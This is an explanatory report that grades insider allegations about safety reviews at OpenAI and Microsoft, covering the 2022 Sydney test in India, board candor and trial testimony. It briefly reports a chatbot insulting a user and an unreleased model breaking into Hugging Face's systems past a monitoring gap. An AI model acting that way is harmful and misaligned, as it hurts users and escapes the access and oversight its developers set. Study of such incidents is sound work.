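# Insider claims about safety processes at AI companies, checked against later evidence

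## What counts as an insider claim, and how claims are graded

An insider claim is an allegation about an AI company's safety process by someone who had access to the company's internal workings: a current or former employee, a contractor or a board member. Since 2022, insiders have alleged that companies skipped safety reviews, rushed tests, withheld resources they had promised to safety researchers, and disregarded warnings. Most of the claims concern OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Others concern Microsoft, a long-standing partner of OpenAI that sells products built on its models; Anthropic, the maker of Claude; and xAI, the maker of Grok, which Elon Musk founded. OpenAI's large share of the claims may be due as much to its insiders being more willing to talk as to the company being more careless.

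### What a safety process consists of

A safety process is the set of reviews, tests, approvals, resources and reporting channels a company uses to try to find and limit harm from its models. For most of the period since 2022, companies wrote their own rules for these processes, so an insider who alleges a breach is usually accusing the company of breaking a promise rather than a law.

Tests before release measure what a model can do in dangerous fields, such as hacking or biology, and whether its safeguards hold when people attack them. OpenAI has given independent evaluators early versions of its models since GPT-4. When asked about o3, a reasoning model, OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had worked with the American and British AI safety institutes and with three private labs. It added that outside assessors had received both early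 checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) and the final candidates for launch. An insider and a company can therefore give conflicting accounts of "the model" and both be right, if they are describing different snapshots.

Someone then has to read the results and decide whether to clear, delay or refuse the model. Several bodies at OpenAI share that job, including a committee of its board of directors. OpenAI made this an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024).

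Safety work also needs staff and compute, the computing power used to train, run and study models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its new monitoring system uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors (inference is running a model, as opposed to training it). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described this as "a fifth of the machine", which is a much larger quantity. The same mistake is easy to make with any claim about a share of compute, so the first step in checking one is to establish what total the percentage refers to.

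The last item is channels for raising concerns. Under OpenAI's current rules, any employee may report a suspected violation, and the company commits to tracking and investigating it.

### The Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) is a joint Microsoft and OpenAI body that reviews powerful models before release. Microsoft (2023) described it in a policy update dated 26 October, written for the UK AI Safety Summit. The two companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 and together defined capability thresholds. A model that crosses a threshold needs a review before its first release or its "downstream deployment", meaning its use in further products. Staff prepare files for the board that record how they identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, with results from adversarial tests and outside evaluations where appropriate. By the time of the update, the board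 had reviewed several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft did not name the board's members. It said that it afterwards runs its own review of the model inside a finished product. Anyone alleging that a model "skipped safety review" therefore has to specify which review, since a product could pass Microsoft's own check without reaching the joint board.

### The Preparedness Framework

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's written rulebook for testing models for severe risks and deciding whether to release them. It has had two versions, and each claim is checked against the one in force at the time. The first, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, covers four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, roughly a model's capacity to act, spread or improve itself without human help. Staff score each risk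 as low, medium, high or critical, once before safeguards and once after. In cybersecurity, for example, a model scored medium might make attackers more than twice as fast at key tasks, while one scored critical could find and exploit unknown flaws in any software unaided. OpenAI may release a model only if it scores medium or below after safeguards, and may develop it further only if it scores high or below.

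The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), took effect in April 2025 with three categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels and moved persuasion to other company policies. A model that reaches the High threshold now needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Many real harms fall below that threshold, so an insider may be right about one of them without showing that OpenAI breached the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains the company's first Critical rating, which it gave to its model Astra for cybersecurity in September 2026. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced that it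 would revise the framework.

Test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members for one-year terms. The group reads a report on the model's capabilities, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and can ask for deeper tests. If the model has crossed one, the group also reads a report on the safeguards and judges whether they suffice. It then makes a recommendation to the chief executive or the designate, who makes the decision and may accept any remaining risk. The board of directors may reverse that decision. Under both versions of the framework, leadership can decide without the group's participation, and the group has no power to "filibuster". A claim that OpenAI overrode its safety advisers would therefore not in itself show that the company broke the framework,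 though the override might be reckless.

### Which claims qualify

A claim qualifies for grading if it names an event, number, date or decision that an outsider could in principle check. The document needed to check it may still be on a company server, and we don't need to know that it exists, only that it could. "Management cancelled the April review" qualifies, but "Management never cared about safety" does not, because no log or set of minutes could confirm or refute it. General statements about culture are included only if the insider attached a checkable detail, and only that detail is graded.

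This rule excludes general statements about a company's culture, even though insiders may be right about it and culture may matter more than any single missed review. A grade on such a statement would mostly reflect the grader's sympathies. The rule also biases the sample, because people tend to give dates and figures when they were close to an event or kept documents from it. The claims that qualify are therefore probably better founded than insider claims in general, and the share of them that holds up should not be read as a measure of how reliable insiders are.

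To learn about internal decisions, outsiders have depended mostly on what companies chose to publish, what journalists obtained and what courts compelled. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, introduced another route for outside checks. Evaluators from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce now work on site to assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring.

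### The five grades

| Grade | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | The accused party admits it, an authenticated document shows it, an outsider reproduces it, or a witness swears to it first-hand and nothing contradicts the witness |
| Partly confirmed | At least one part of the claim is confirmed and at least one is not |
| Contested | Informed parties give conflicting accounts, or only unnamed sources support the claim, and nothing available decides it |
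| Refuted | Evidence that would count as confirmation shows the opposite of the claim |
| Open | The claim is too recent, or depends on a date still to come, so nobody could yet expect evidence either way |

Each kind of confirmation adds something that an insider's word alone lacks. A company that admits a failing speaks against its own interest. An internal document usually predates the dispute, so its writer had less reason to slant it. A test that an outsider can repeat does not depend on anyone's memory. Sworn witnesses risk a perjury charge and face questions from the other side's lawyers, as happened in *Musk v. Altman*, the suit over OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that the case went to trial in federal court in Oakland in April 2026. Testimony must be strictly first-hand. A witness who swears that a colleague described a cancelled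 review confirms that the conversation took place, but not that anyone cancelled the review.

Companies seldom word their admissions as confessions. During a test, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later wrote that its monitoring had focused on the workloads it considered riskiest and had not covered all training and inference in which models used tools. That is enough to confirm a gap in monitoring, but a critic who claimed that the choice to focus on those workloads was unreasonable would need other evidence.

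Company denials are held to the same standard as insider claims, because the company is also an interested party. A denial, however firm, can make a claim contested, but refuting the claim requires a document, an admission, a reproduction or uncontradicted first-hand testimony that points against it. The company's silence isn't evidence for or against a claim. The scheme fits badly when a named insider makes an unsworn allegation and the company neither admits nor denies it. Such a claim is graded as contested because the available evidence can't settle it, although the word overstates how much is actually disputed.

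### Why several unnamed sources are not enough

News reports about AI companies often rely on sources described only as "five people familiar with the matter" or something similar. Whether five sources come close to proving a claim depends on how they learned what they told the reporter, and a reader can rarely find that out.

A small calculation shows how much turns on this. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that an allegation has a one-in-five chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that an insider is three times as likely to make the allegation if it is true as if it is false. One insider then multiplies the odds by 3, to 3 to 4, or a chance of about 43%. Five insiders who each watched the event for themselves, and whose errors are unrelated, multiply the odds by 3 five times over:

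3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

The odds become 243 to 4, and the chance rises above 98%. But if all five heard the story from the same colleague, or read the same message in a staff channel, their accounts together count for about as much as one, and the chance stays near 43%. The figures are invented to show how much it matters whether sources are independent. The published story will often look identical in both cases.

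Reporters usually know their unnamed sources' names, and a careful reporter will have asked each source how he or she knew. Insiders also have decent reasons to stay anonymous. TechCentral reported that, until May 2024, OpenAI had a policy that cancelled the equity of former staff who spoke out against it. So a contested grade on a claim from unnamed sources does not mean they made it up, and many such claims may be true. If an unnamed source hands over a document and somebody authenticates it, the document confirms the claim, and the source's name no longer matters.

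### How one sentence splits into parts

Insiders usually make several claims at once. For example, an engineer at a fictional company might tell a newspaper, "They cut the fraud tests on the spring model from six weeks to ten days, against our own release policy, because the chief executive wanted to beat a rival, and customers lost money over it." The engineer is alleging an event, a broken rule, a motive and a harm, and each needs its own evidence.

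Suppose Acme's test log comes out in a lawsuit, and Acme accepts that it is genuine. The log shows six weeks for testing in the original plan and ten days in the final one, so the event is confirmed. The release policy in force that spring also comes out. It required staff to finish a list of tests but didn't set how long testing had to last, and the log shows that they finished every test, so the alleged breach of policy is refuted. The motive is contested, because a former vice president recalls talk of the rival, the chief executive testifies that an expiring data-center contract set the date, and no memo settles the question. The harm is the hardest part to establish, because it requires both a loss and a reason to think that longer testing would have prevented it. It stays open because a bank's study of the fraud cases isn't due until next summer.

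The claim as a whole is partly confirmed, and a single verdict on the engineer's credibility would hide which parts were right. Acme could truthfully announce that the engineer was wrong about the policy, while the engineer's lawyer could truthfully announce that the log had proved the engineer right.

An insider's claim that a real company broke a rule needs particular care. Neither version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a minimum number of days for testing. Proof that OpenAI shortened its tests would therefore not prove a violation, unless a required test was left undone as a result or the company had separately made a more specific promise about time.

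## 2022: Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

In late 2022, Microsoft tested a chatbot for its Bing search engine on members of the public in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, later alleged that the chatbot ran on GPT-4, a model OpenAI did not announce until March 2023. He also alleged that the Deployment Safety Board, the joint Microsoft and OpenAI body that reviews powerful models before release, had not approved its use. Journalists who interviewed other insiders reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, kept the matter from the company's directors. The table splits the story into five parts. Harm has a row because readers tend to assume it, although no insider definitely claimed it.

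| Part | Grade | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tested a chatbot in India | Confirmed | Microsoft's statement, February 2023 |
| The model was GPT-4 | Confirmed | Microsoft's admission, June 2024 |
| The safety board had not approved it | Confirmed | The same admission, with sworn testimony from May 2026 |
| Altman knew and did not tell the directors | Contested | Nothing yet |
| Harm followed | Contested | Nothing yet |

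### The chatbot called Sydney

On 23 November 2022, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. According to *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023), Gupta wrote that Sydney "became rude" after being compared with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, Sydney allegedly replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though they resembled what other users encountered three months later.

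Another user wrote that the bot "either needs to be removed or fixed completely", Semafor reported. The customer service representative who replied on the forum did not seem to know what the complaint was about and asked whether it concerned Bing. Microsoft had apparently not told its support staff about the test.

Hardly anyone noticed the thread until February 2023, when Microsoft launched its new Bing with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. The chatbot told Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the data-mapping firm Nomic, then found Gupta's post and suggested that Microsoft had tested Sydney in India and Indonesia before the American launch. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who publicized the find, at first thought it was a hoax.

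Microsoft confirmed that it had run a test. Its spokesperson Caitlin Roulston told The Verge that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which the company had begun testing in India in late 2020. She said that what the company learned there had helped with the new Bing. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's advertising and web services, had tweeted that Sydney ran in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

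Roulston's statement settles only the first part of the claim. Sydney must have started on another model, because GPT-4 did not exist in late 2020. But Microsoft gave only the date testing began, and it could have changed models during the two-year test. The statement could be accurate even if Sydney was running on GPT-4 by the end of 2022.

In March 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft had confirmed the new Bing had been using an early version of GPT-4 for the previous five weeks. Anyone who put the two statements together would have concluded that the public first got access to GPT-4 in February 2023 and that users in India had tried an older model. That conclusion was false, though both statements may have been true.

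### Kokotajlo's claim and Microsoft's reversal

The allegation about GPT-4 appears to have first become public on Tuesday 4 June 2024, in a New York Times report by Roose. That day, the group he reported on, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking AI companies not to retaliate against staff who warn the public about risks. The signers included Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign exit paperwork that would have barred him from criticizing OpenAI. Neither the letter nor Kokotajlo's own statement, both reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, mentions India. According to a summary of the allegation that Friday in Transformer, a weekly AI newsletter, Kokotajlo said OpenAI had let Microsoft use GPT-4 in India without a safety board's approval.

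Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied to the Times that GPT-4 had played any part in the India tests, according to the Indian news site Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. If Shaw had been right, the rest of Kokotajlo's allegation would also have been wrong, since an unused model needed no approval. OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held told the Times that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems" and welcomed rigorous debate. Her statement, as thezvi quoted it, did not address India.

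Microsoft then reversed itself between 4 and 7 June 2024. Transformer's issue of 7 June reported that, after the Times article came out, Microsoft had admitted Kokotajlo was telling the truth. Madhyamam instead places the admission after an investigation that The New Yorker published in April 2026. Its writer probably confused that investigation with the Times article, though Microsoft may have confirmed the point again in 2026.

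The claim came a little over 18 months after Gupta's complaint, and Microsoft's admission followed within three days. Microsoft had run the test and could have found out which model it used, but someone had to ask about the model specifically, and in February 2023 reporters were asking about rude replies. Shaw's denial may have been an honest mistake, given how old the test was and how little Microsoft's own support staff had known about it. Still, anyone who took the denial as a refutation on 4 June would have been proved wrong by the end of the week.

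### Whether the safety board had approved the test

Accounts differ on how much Microsoft admitted. Transformer reports that the company accepted Kokotajlo's whole allegation, including the missing approval. Madhyamam reports only that Microsoft confirmed testing GPT-4 on Bing in India. If Microsoft confirmed only the test, the claim that approval was missing needs separate evidence.

Rosie Campbell testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial on 7 May 2026. She had joined OpenAI in 2021 and was on its "AGI readiness" team, which worked on preparing for artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities. She left in 2024 after the company disbanded the team. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she pointed to an incident in which Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment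 Safety Board had evaluated it.

Campbell was at OpenAI when the test took place, and she spoke under oath. On cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that building such a system probably required a great deal of money. She also gave her "speculative opinion" that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's own company. Both concessions help OpenAI in a dispute with Musk, but neither bears on what happened in India, and TechCrunch does not report that the lawyers challenged that part of her evidence. TechCrunch also does not explain how she knew that the review hadn't happened. If a colleague told her, her word alone would not confirm it. Her testimony is enough when combined with Microsoft's admission, as Transformer reported it, and the lack of any known denial on this point since. Still, the missing approval is the least secure of the three confirmed parts.

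David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, also told the jury that if something needs a safety review, "it needs to happen". This is an opinion about how much a missed review matters, and it doesn't add to the evidence that one was missed.

One earlier Microsoft statement seems to suggest otherwise. Its October 2023 policy update listed GPT-4 among the models that had been through the joint review. But the update gave no date for that review, so the statement would be true even if the board reviewed GPT-4 only after the India test. The main difficulty for Microsoft is that the same document requires the review before a model is first released or used in a further product.

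People in India were using GPT-4 through Bing, which is hard to describe as anything other than use in a further product, though Microsoft might answer that a limited trial is not a release. Limited trials do have some value. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that things like his conversation with Sydney "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That is a reason to test with real users at some stage, but a company can do so as easily after a review as before one.

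It is less clear which company was more at fault. Kokotajlo's complaint was that OpenAI *let* Microsoft go ahead. According to Madhyamam, OpenAI advised against the test but Microsoft proceeded anyway, which would put most of the blame on Microsoft. No other published account of the India test includes that advice, and Madhyamam may have confused it with a different dispute. Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had urged Microsoft not to rush GPT-4 into Bing, because reducing the inaccurate and strange answers might take time. That warning concerned Bing in general, so it supports OpenAI's image as the more cautious partner but doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI tried to stop the test in India. The grade therefore covers only the missing approval, not who should have insisted on it.

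### What Altman told the directors

Some retellings confuse the two boards involved in the story. Altman allegedly kept the test from OpenAI's board of directors, which could dismiss him, not from the Deployment Safety Board.

The most detailed version comes from Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter and the author of a book about Altman. According to the summary of her account in TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's Firing* (2025), Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman sat through a six-hour board meeting after the test began without mentioning the breach. An independent director then heard about it in a hallway conversation. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* adds that an employee told the director. Madhyamam, drawing on The New Yorker, identifies the director as Tasha McCauley.

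Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman’s OpenAI ouster* (2025) and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* give much the same account. All four summaries of the directors' side rely on Hagey's reporting, either in her book or in the Journal, so they count as one source. The New Yorker's investigation, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, is a second source, although both sets of reporters may have spoken to some of the same people.

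This part of the claim holds only if Altman knew about the test and didn't tell the directors. That he didn't tell them is fairly well supported, since one director learned of the test from an employee, evidently not having heard about it from Altman, and none of these accounts includes a denial from him.

The second is mostly inference. Someone at OpenAI knew enough to stop a director in a hallway, and if staff were calling the test a breach, Altman had probably heard about it too. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time, said that the incident was "kind of completely ignored", which suggests that it was known inside the company. But Madhyamam reports that nobody disclosed the test to OpenAI's leadership at the time. If that is right, Altman may have learned of it late, perhaps even after the meeting. A message to him dated before the meeting or his own sworn account would settle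 the question.

McCauley testified at the same hearing as Campbell that the directors had lacked confidence in the information reaching them. TechCrunch calls the India deployment one of the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but India is not among the examples it reports from her testimony. Her testimony supports a broader complaint about candor, which includes other disputes over what the directors heard, but it doesn't show what Altman knew about this test. His knowledge of the test remains contested, and there is much stronger evidence that he didn't tell the directors about it than that he knew about it.

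### Whether anyone came to harm

Campbell told the court that the model did not present a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", with safety processes that people could rely on the company to follow. Her statement about the risk makes the rest of her testimony easier to believe, because a witness who wanted to make the incident sound as bad as possible would hardly have volunteered it.

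A low-risk test can still cause harm, and Gupta's complaint is the closest thing to evidence that this one did. If the replies are genuine, a Microsoft chatbot insulted a member of the public during an undisclosed experiment. Microsoft did not comment on the exchange when Mollman asked about it. No one has shown that Gupta was talking to GPT-4 rather than to one of the older models that had run Sydney since 2020. Even if it was GPT-4, the insult would be a result of skipping the review only if the review would have caught the problem, and a board concerned with dangerous capabilities might well have approved a rude chatbot.

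Better monitoring would have been more likely to help. After Roose's article, Microsoft limited the number of exchanges per conversation, and Jordi Ribas, its vice president for search and AI, explained that very long chats could confuse the underlying model. If Parakhin's team had noticed the forum posts in November, Microsoft could have tried a similar limit before the February launch.

Microsoft and OpenAI can fairly point out that the missed review has no known victim, but Campbell's argument about precedent doesn't depend on anyone having been harmed. If staff may skip a review whenever they expect a model to be harmless, reviews will catch only the dangers that someone already suspects.

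## 2022 to 2023: What OpenAI's board was told about safety approvals

Insiders have complained about Altman's candor on much more than the India test. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed him, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Many staff threatened to resign, and Altman returned as chief executive the following week. Former directors and executives have since described what he told them, or failed to tell them, about safety approvals and a product launch. Another story, about a letter warning the directors of a dangerous discovery, reached the press within days of the firing.

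| Part | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| In late 2022 Altman told the directors that features of a coming model had approval, when the most controversial did not | Contested | No sworn account or document on this exchange |
| In 2023 he told Mira Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had said a new model needed no safety board review | Confirmed | Murati's sworn testimony |
| The lawyers had not said so | Contested | Murati relied on what a colleague told her |
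| OpenAI released that model without the review | Contested | Sworn accounts conflict |
| Altman did not tell the outside directors before ChatGPT's launch | Confirmed | Sworn testimony of three former directors |
| Researchers wrote to the directors about Q* | Contested | Unnamed sources on both sides |
| OpenAI had a research project called Q* | Confirmed | Altman's remark about a leak |
| Altman meant to deceive | Contested | He denied it under oath |

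### The lawsuit that put the witnesses under oath

Most of the sworn evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it roughly $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued on 5 August 2024, according to Schrager, in *Altman defends OpenAI mission in Musk charitable trust trial*. He accused Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company of turning a charity into a business for private gain, and Microsoft of helping them. He wanted as much as $150 billion to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, and Altman and Brockman removed from their posts. OpenAI answered that Musk had himself favored a for-profit company, provided he controlled it. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) also reports OpenAI's argument that the suit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of Musk's xAI.

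Lawyers deposed most of the central figures on video in 2025. The court unsealed parts of those depositions in January 2026, as Heath (2026) reported in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. On 6 May 2026, jurors at the trial watched the depositions of Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had been a director from 2021 to 2023. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified in person the same day. Jurors watched McCauley's deposition on 7 May. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had been chief scientist and a director, took the stand on 11 May, and Altman on 12 May.

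The jury rejected Musk's suit, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. It found that he had sued too late under the statute of limitations, so it did not have to decide whether the defendants had done anything wrong. The verdict therefore doesn't help assess the claims about safety approvals. A verdict on the merits would have helped only a little, because the jurors had to decide whether the defendants had betrayed a charitable purpose, and Musk's lawyers brought up the safety episodes largely to attack Altman's honesty.

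The testimony is valuable regardless of who won the case, but little documentary evidence accompanied it. *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported no "smoking-gun document" after two weeks. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said the case came down to whom the jurors believed.

### The features said to have approval

In late 2022, around the time of the India test, Altman allegedly told the board that features of an upcoming model, presumably GPT-4, had been approved. Toner then found that the most controversial of these features had not been approved.

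This claim reached the public through journalists rather than the trial. The New Yorker's investigation drew on memos compiled at OpenAI, including by Sutskever. According to Semafor, the magazine called the memos "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". A memo by someone who set out to make a case against Altman is stronger evidence of what its writer believed than of what Altman said in a meeting.

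Toner has made the general complaint under oath. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, an account of the seventh day of the trial, reports her testimony that Altman did not give the directors "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. She also brought up Microsoft's unapproved release of GPT-4. But the accounts of her deposition do not include the exchange about the features. Her general testimony can't confirm that unsworn example, and the claim is contested.

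Toner's testimony also gives Altman a possible excuse. She said that the Deployment Safety Board's procedures became "less slapdash" over her time as a director, which implies that they were more slapdash in 2022. Under such a process, a chief executive might honestly believe that a whole package had approval when the reviewers had cleared only the easy items. Altman might also have meant approval by some other group. Comparing the minutes of the directors' meeting with the safety board's dated decisions would show whether his statement was false, but not whether he knew it was.

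### GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyers' supposed clearance

The evidence is better for an episode in 2023, because Murati took part in it and described it under oath. She testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new GPT model did not have to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, her full answer was "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

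Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021, and his account did not match what Altman had told her. She then sent the model through the review anyway.

Murati's testimony confirms that Altman made the statement, since she heard him make it and no witness is on record as denying that conversation. It also confirms that Kwon told her something different. It does not establish whether the legal department had given such advice, because Murati had only Kwon's account of that. The lawyer asked only for her understanding, using the words "as you understand it".

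When OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy questioned Sutskever on 1 October 2025, she asked whether he was sure that Kwon was general counsel during the episode. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he could not remember Kwon's title. If somebody else was running the legal department by then, Altman could have been passing on that person's advice without Kwon knowing, but none of the reported testimony supports this. Murati's version is likelier on the current evidence, but confirming it would take Kwon's own sworn account or a message from the time.

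Murati and Sutskever count as one source on this episode, because Sutskever's account came from Murati. In the autumn of 2023 he sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman, with a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Under Eddy's questioning, he agreed that every screenshot in that section had come from Murati. He had never spoken to Kwon about it. "I got this information from Mira, and I believed it," he said. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, and he had come to realize that he didn't know whether Altman had been for or against sending it.

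Sutskever drew the same conclusion. He testified that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and that secondhand knowledge should prompt further investigation. He had not investigated further in 2023. When asked why he hadn't spoken to the people named in the memo, he said it had not occurred to him. A short conversation with Kwon that November might have resolved a point that was still in doubt after a federal trial.

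#### Whether the model skipped the review

Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, went further than Murati. He contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was necessary. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo asked David Schizer, the expert on nonprofit governance, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Neither Molo's assumption nor Schizer's answer is evidence that the conduct occurred.

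Some evidence from Toner supports Molo's side. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said in her deposition that her concerns grew when OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without the safety board's review, after Altman had told the directors that it needed none. Her account contradicts Murati's testimony, which the jurors had watched the same day as part of Musk's case.

Murati was much better placed to know than Toner, because she was in charge of the technology and, by her own account, made sure the review happened. Toner was an outside director who complained of being poorly informed, and she may have kept believing what Altman told the directors because she never heard that Murati had overruled it. Both accounts could also be right if OpenAI sent the model to the safety board but released it before the review was finished. OpenAI and Microsoft should both have a record of when the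 safety board reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. Until one of them releases it, the claim that the model skipped the review remains contested, and the stronger evidence is against it.

Altman may have been right that the model needed no review. The joint board reviewed models that crossed a capability threshold, and one could reasonably argue that a cheaper version of an already reviewed model crossed no new one. OpenAI did not publish its Preparedness Framework, which might have required a review, until that December. But being right would not excuse inventing a legal opinion, if that is what happened. Murati needed to know whether the lawyers had considered the question.

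Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related" and did not present the episode as a safety scandal. She said she had a very hard job and wanted him to lead clearly and stop undermining her. Nothing in her account or the published summaries of it suggests that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. But she did describe a situation in which the technology chief felt she had to check the chief executive's word about a safety approval. The safeguard worked because she checked, which is somewhat reassuring about that model but less so about the process.

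### How the directors learned of ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2024, Toner said publicly for the first time that the directors had not heard about it beforehand. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said on the podcast *The TED AI Show*, as quoted in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment.

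Toner repeated the claim under oath. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, report her saying that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, and that she was not surprised because she was used to directors not hearing about things. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) also links the remark to ChatGPT. Piedmont Exedra links it to the release of GPT-4, probably by mistake, since Toner's podcast interview was about ChatGPT.

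Two other directors support her. According to TechCrunch, McCauley testified that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch. Zilis said that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about the launch happening "without any semblance of board communication", and that this was the first concern about Altman she had raised internally. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) could suggest that the directors objected while the company was still preparing the release, which would mean they knew about it beforehand. The fuller quotation in the live coverage reads much more naturally as a complaint made afterwards.

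Together, these three witnesses give stronger evidence than Murati and Sutskever do on GPT-4 Turbo, because each was a director and could swear to what she herself had or hadn't heard. The claim is confirmed, except that "the board" should say "the outside directors", because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were directors too and, as the people running the company, presumably knew about its new product. Toner can swear that she learned of the launch from Twitter, but her "we" doesn't establish how each of the others found out.

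The confirmed part concerns oversight, and nobody has shown that it involved breaking a safety rule. Toner concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the directors do their job. OpenAI could answer that it had presented ChatGPT as a research preview, had no idea how popular it would become, and that directors don't normally approve every demo. That is a fair point about the first day, but it is weaker for a nonprofit board whose declared purpose was to oversee a company building powerful AI, and it does not explain why nobody even emailed the directors.

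### The Q* letter

On 22 November 2023, as Altman was returning, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before it fired him. The letter allegedly warned of a powerful discovery that could threaten humanity. Reuters relied on two unnamed people and had not seen the letter. It also reported that some people at OpenAI thought a project called Q* ("Q-star") might be a breakthrough toward AI more capable than humans. The model could solve grade-school mathematics problems, which made researchers optimistic about what more computing power might do.

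A person familiar with the matter, also unnamed, soon told The Verge that the directors had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the firing. Accounts of a message that Murati had sent to staff also conflicted. One of Reuters' sources said that it acknowledged both the project and the letter. OpenAI's spokesperson said that Murati had only told employees what the media were about to report and had not commented on whether it was true.

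Later statements by named people make it unlikely that fear of Q* caused the firing. In her 2024 interview, Toner disputed that a technical advance had frightened the directors, and blamed a long pattern of dishonesty. She testified at the trial that the process began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns about Altman, and that no single act led to the decision. Sutskever gave a similar account under oath. He said he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year and was waiting until most directors were "not obviously friendly" with Altman. The independent directors then asked him for screenshots, and he put together the memo. As chief scientist, he would very likely have known about a discovery that alarmed the company's researchers, yet he gave Altman's conduct as his reason for wanting him out.

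None of this rules out a letter. Researchers could have written one that the directors ignored, or sent it to only one of them. The lack of sworn testimony about a letter also means less than it otherwise would, because the court limited what lawyers could ask about safety. Lopatto (2026) reported an argument over those limits that included the line "Issues of extinction are excluded." A letter about a threat to humanity would have come very close to that subject. The letter's existence remains contested, and there is much less support for the claim that it played a role in the firing.

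The claim that Q* existed is easier to check. When The Verge asked Altman about the project at the end of November 2023, he declined to comment on "that unfortunate leak". Calling it a leak implied that the project was real, and he could have said the reports were wrong but didn't. His answer is enough to confirm that the research existed, but not that it was dangerous. OpenAI had not then published any scale that an outsider could have used to check a claim about danger.

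### Altman's answer, and the law firm's review

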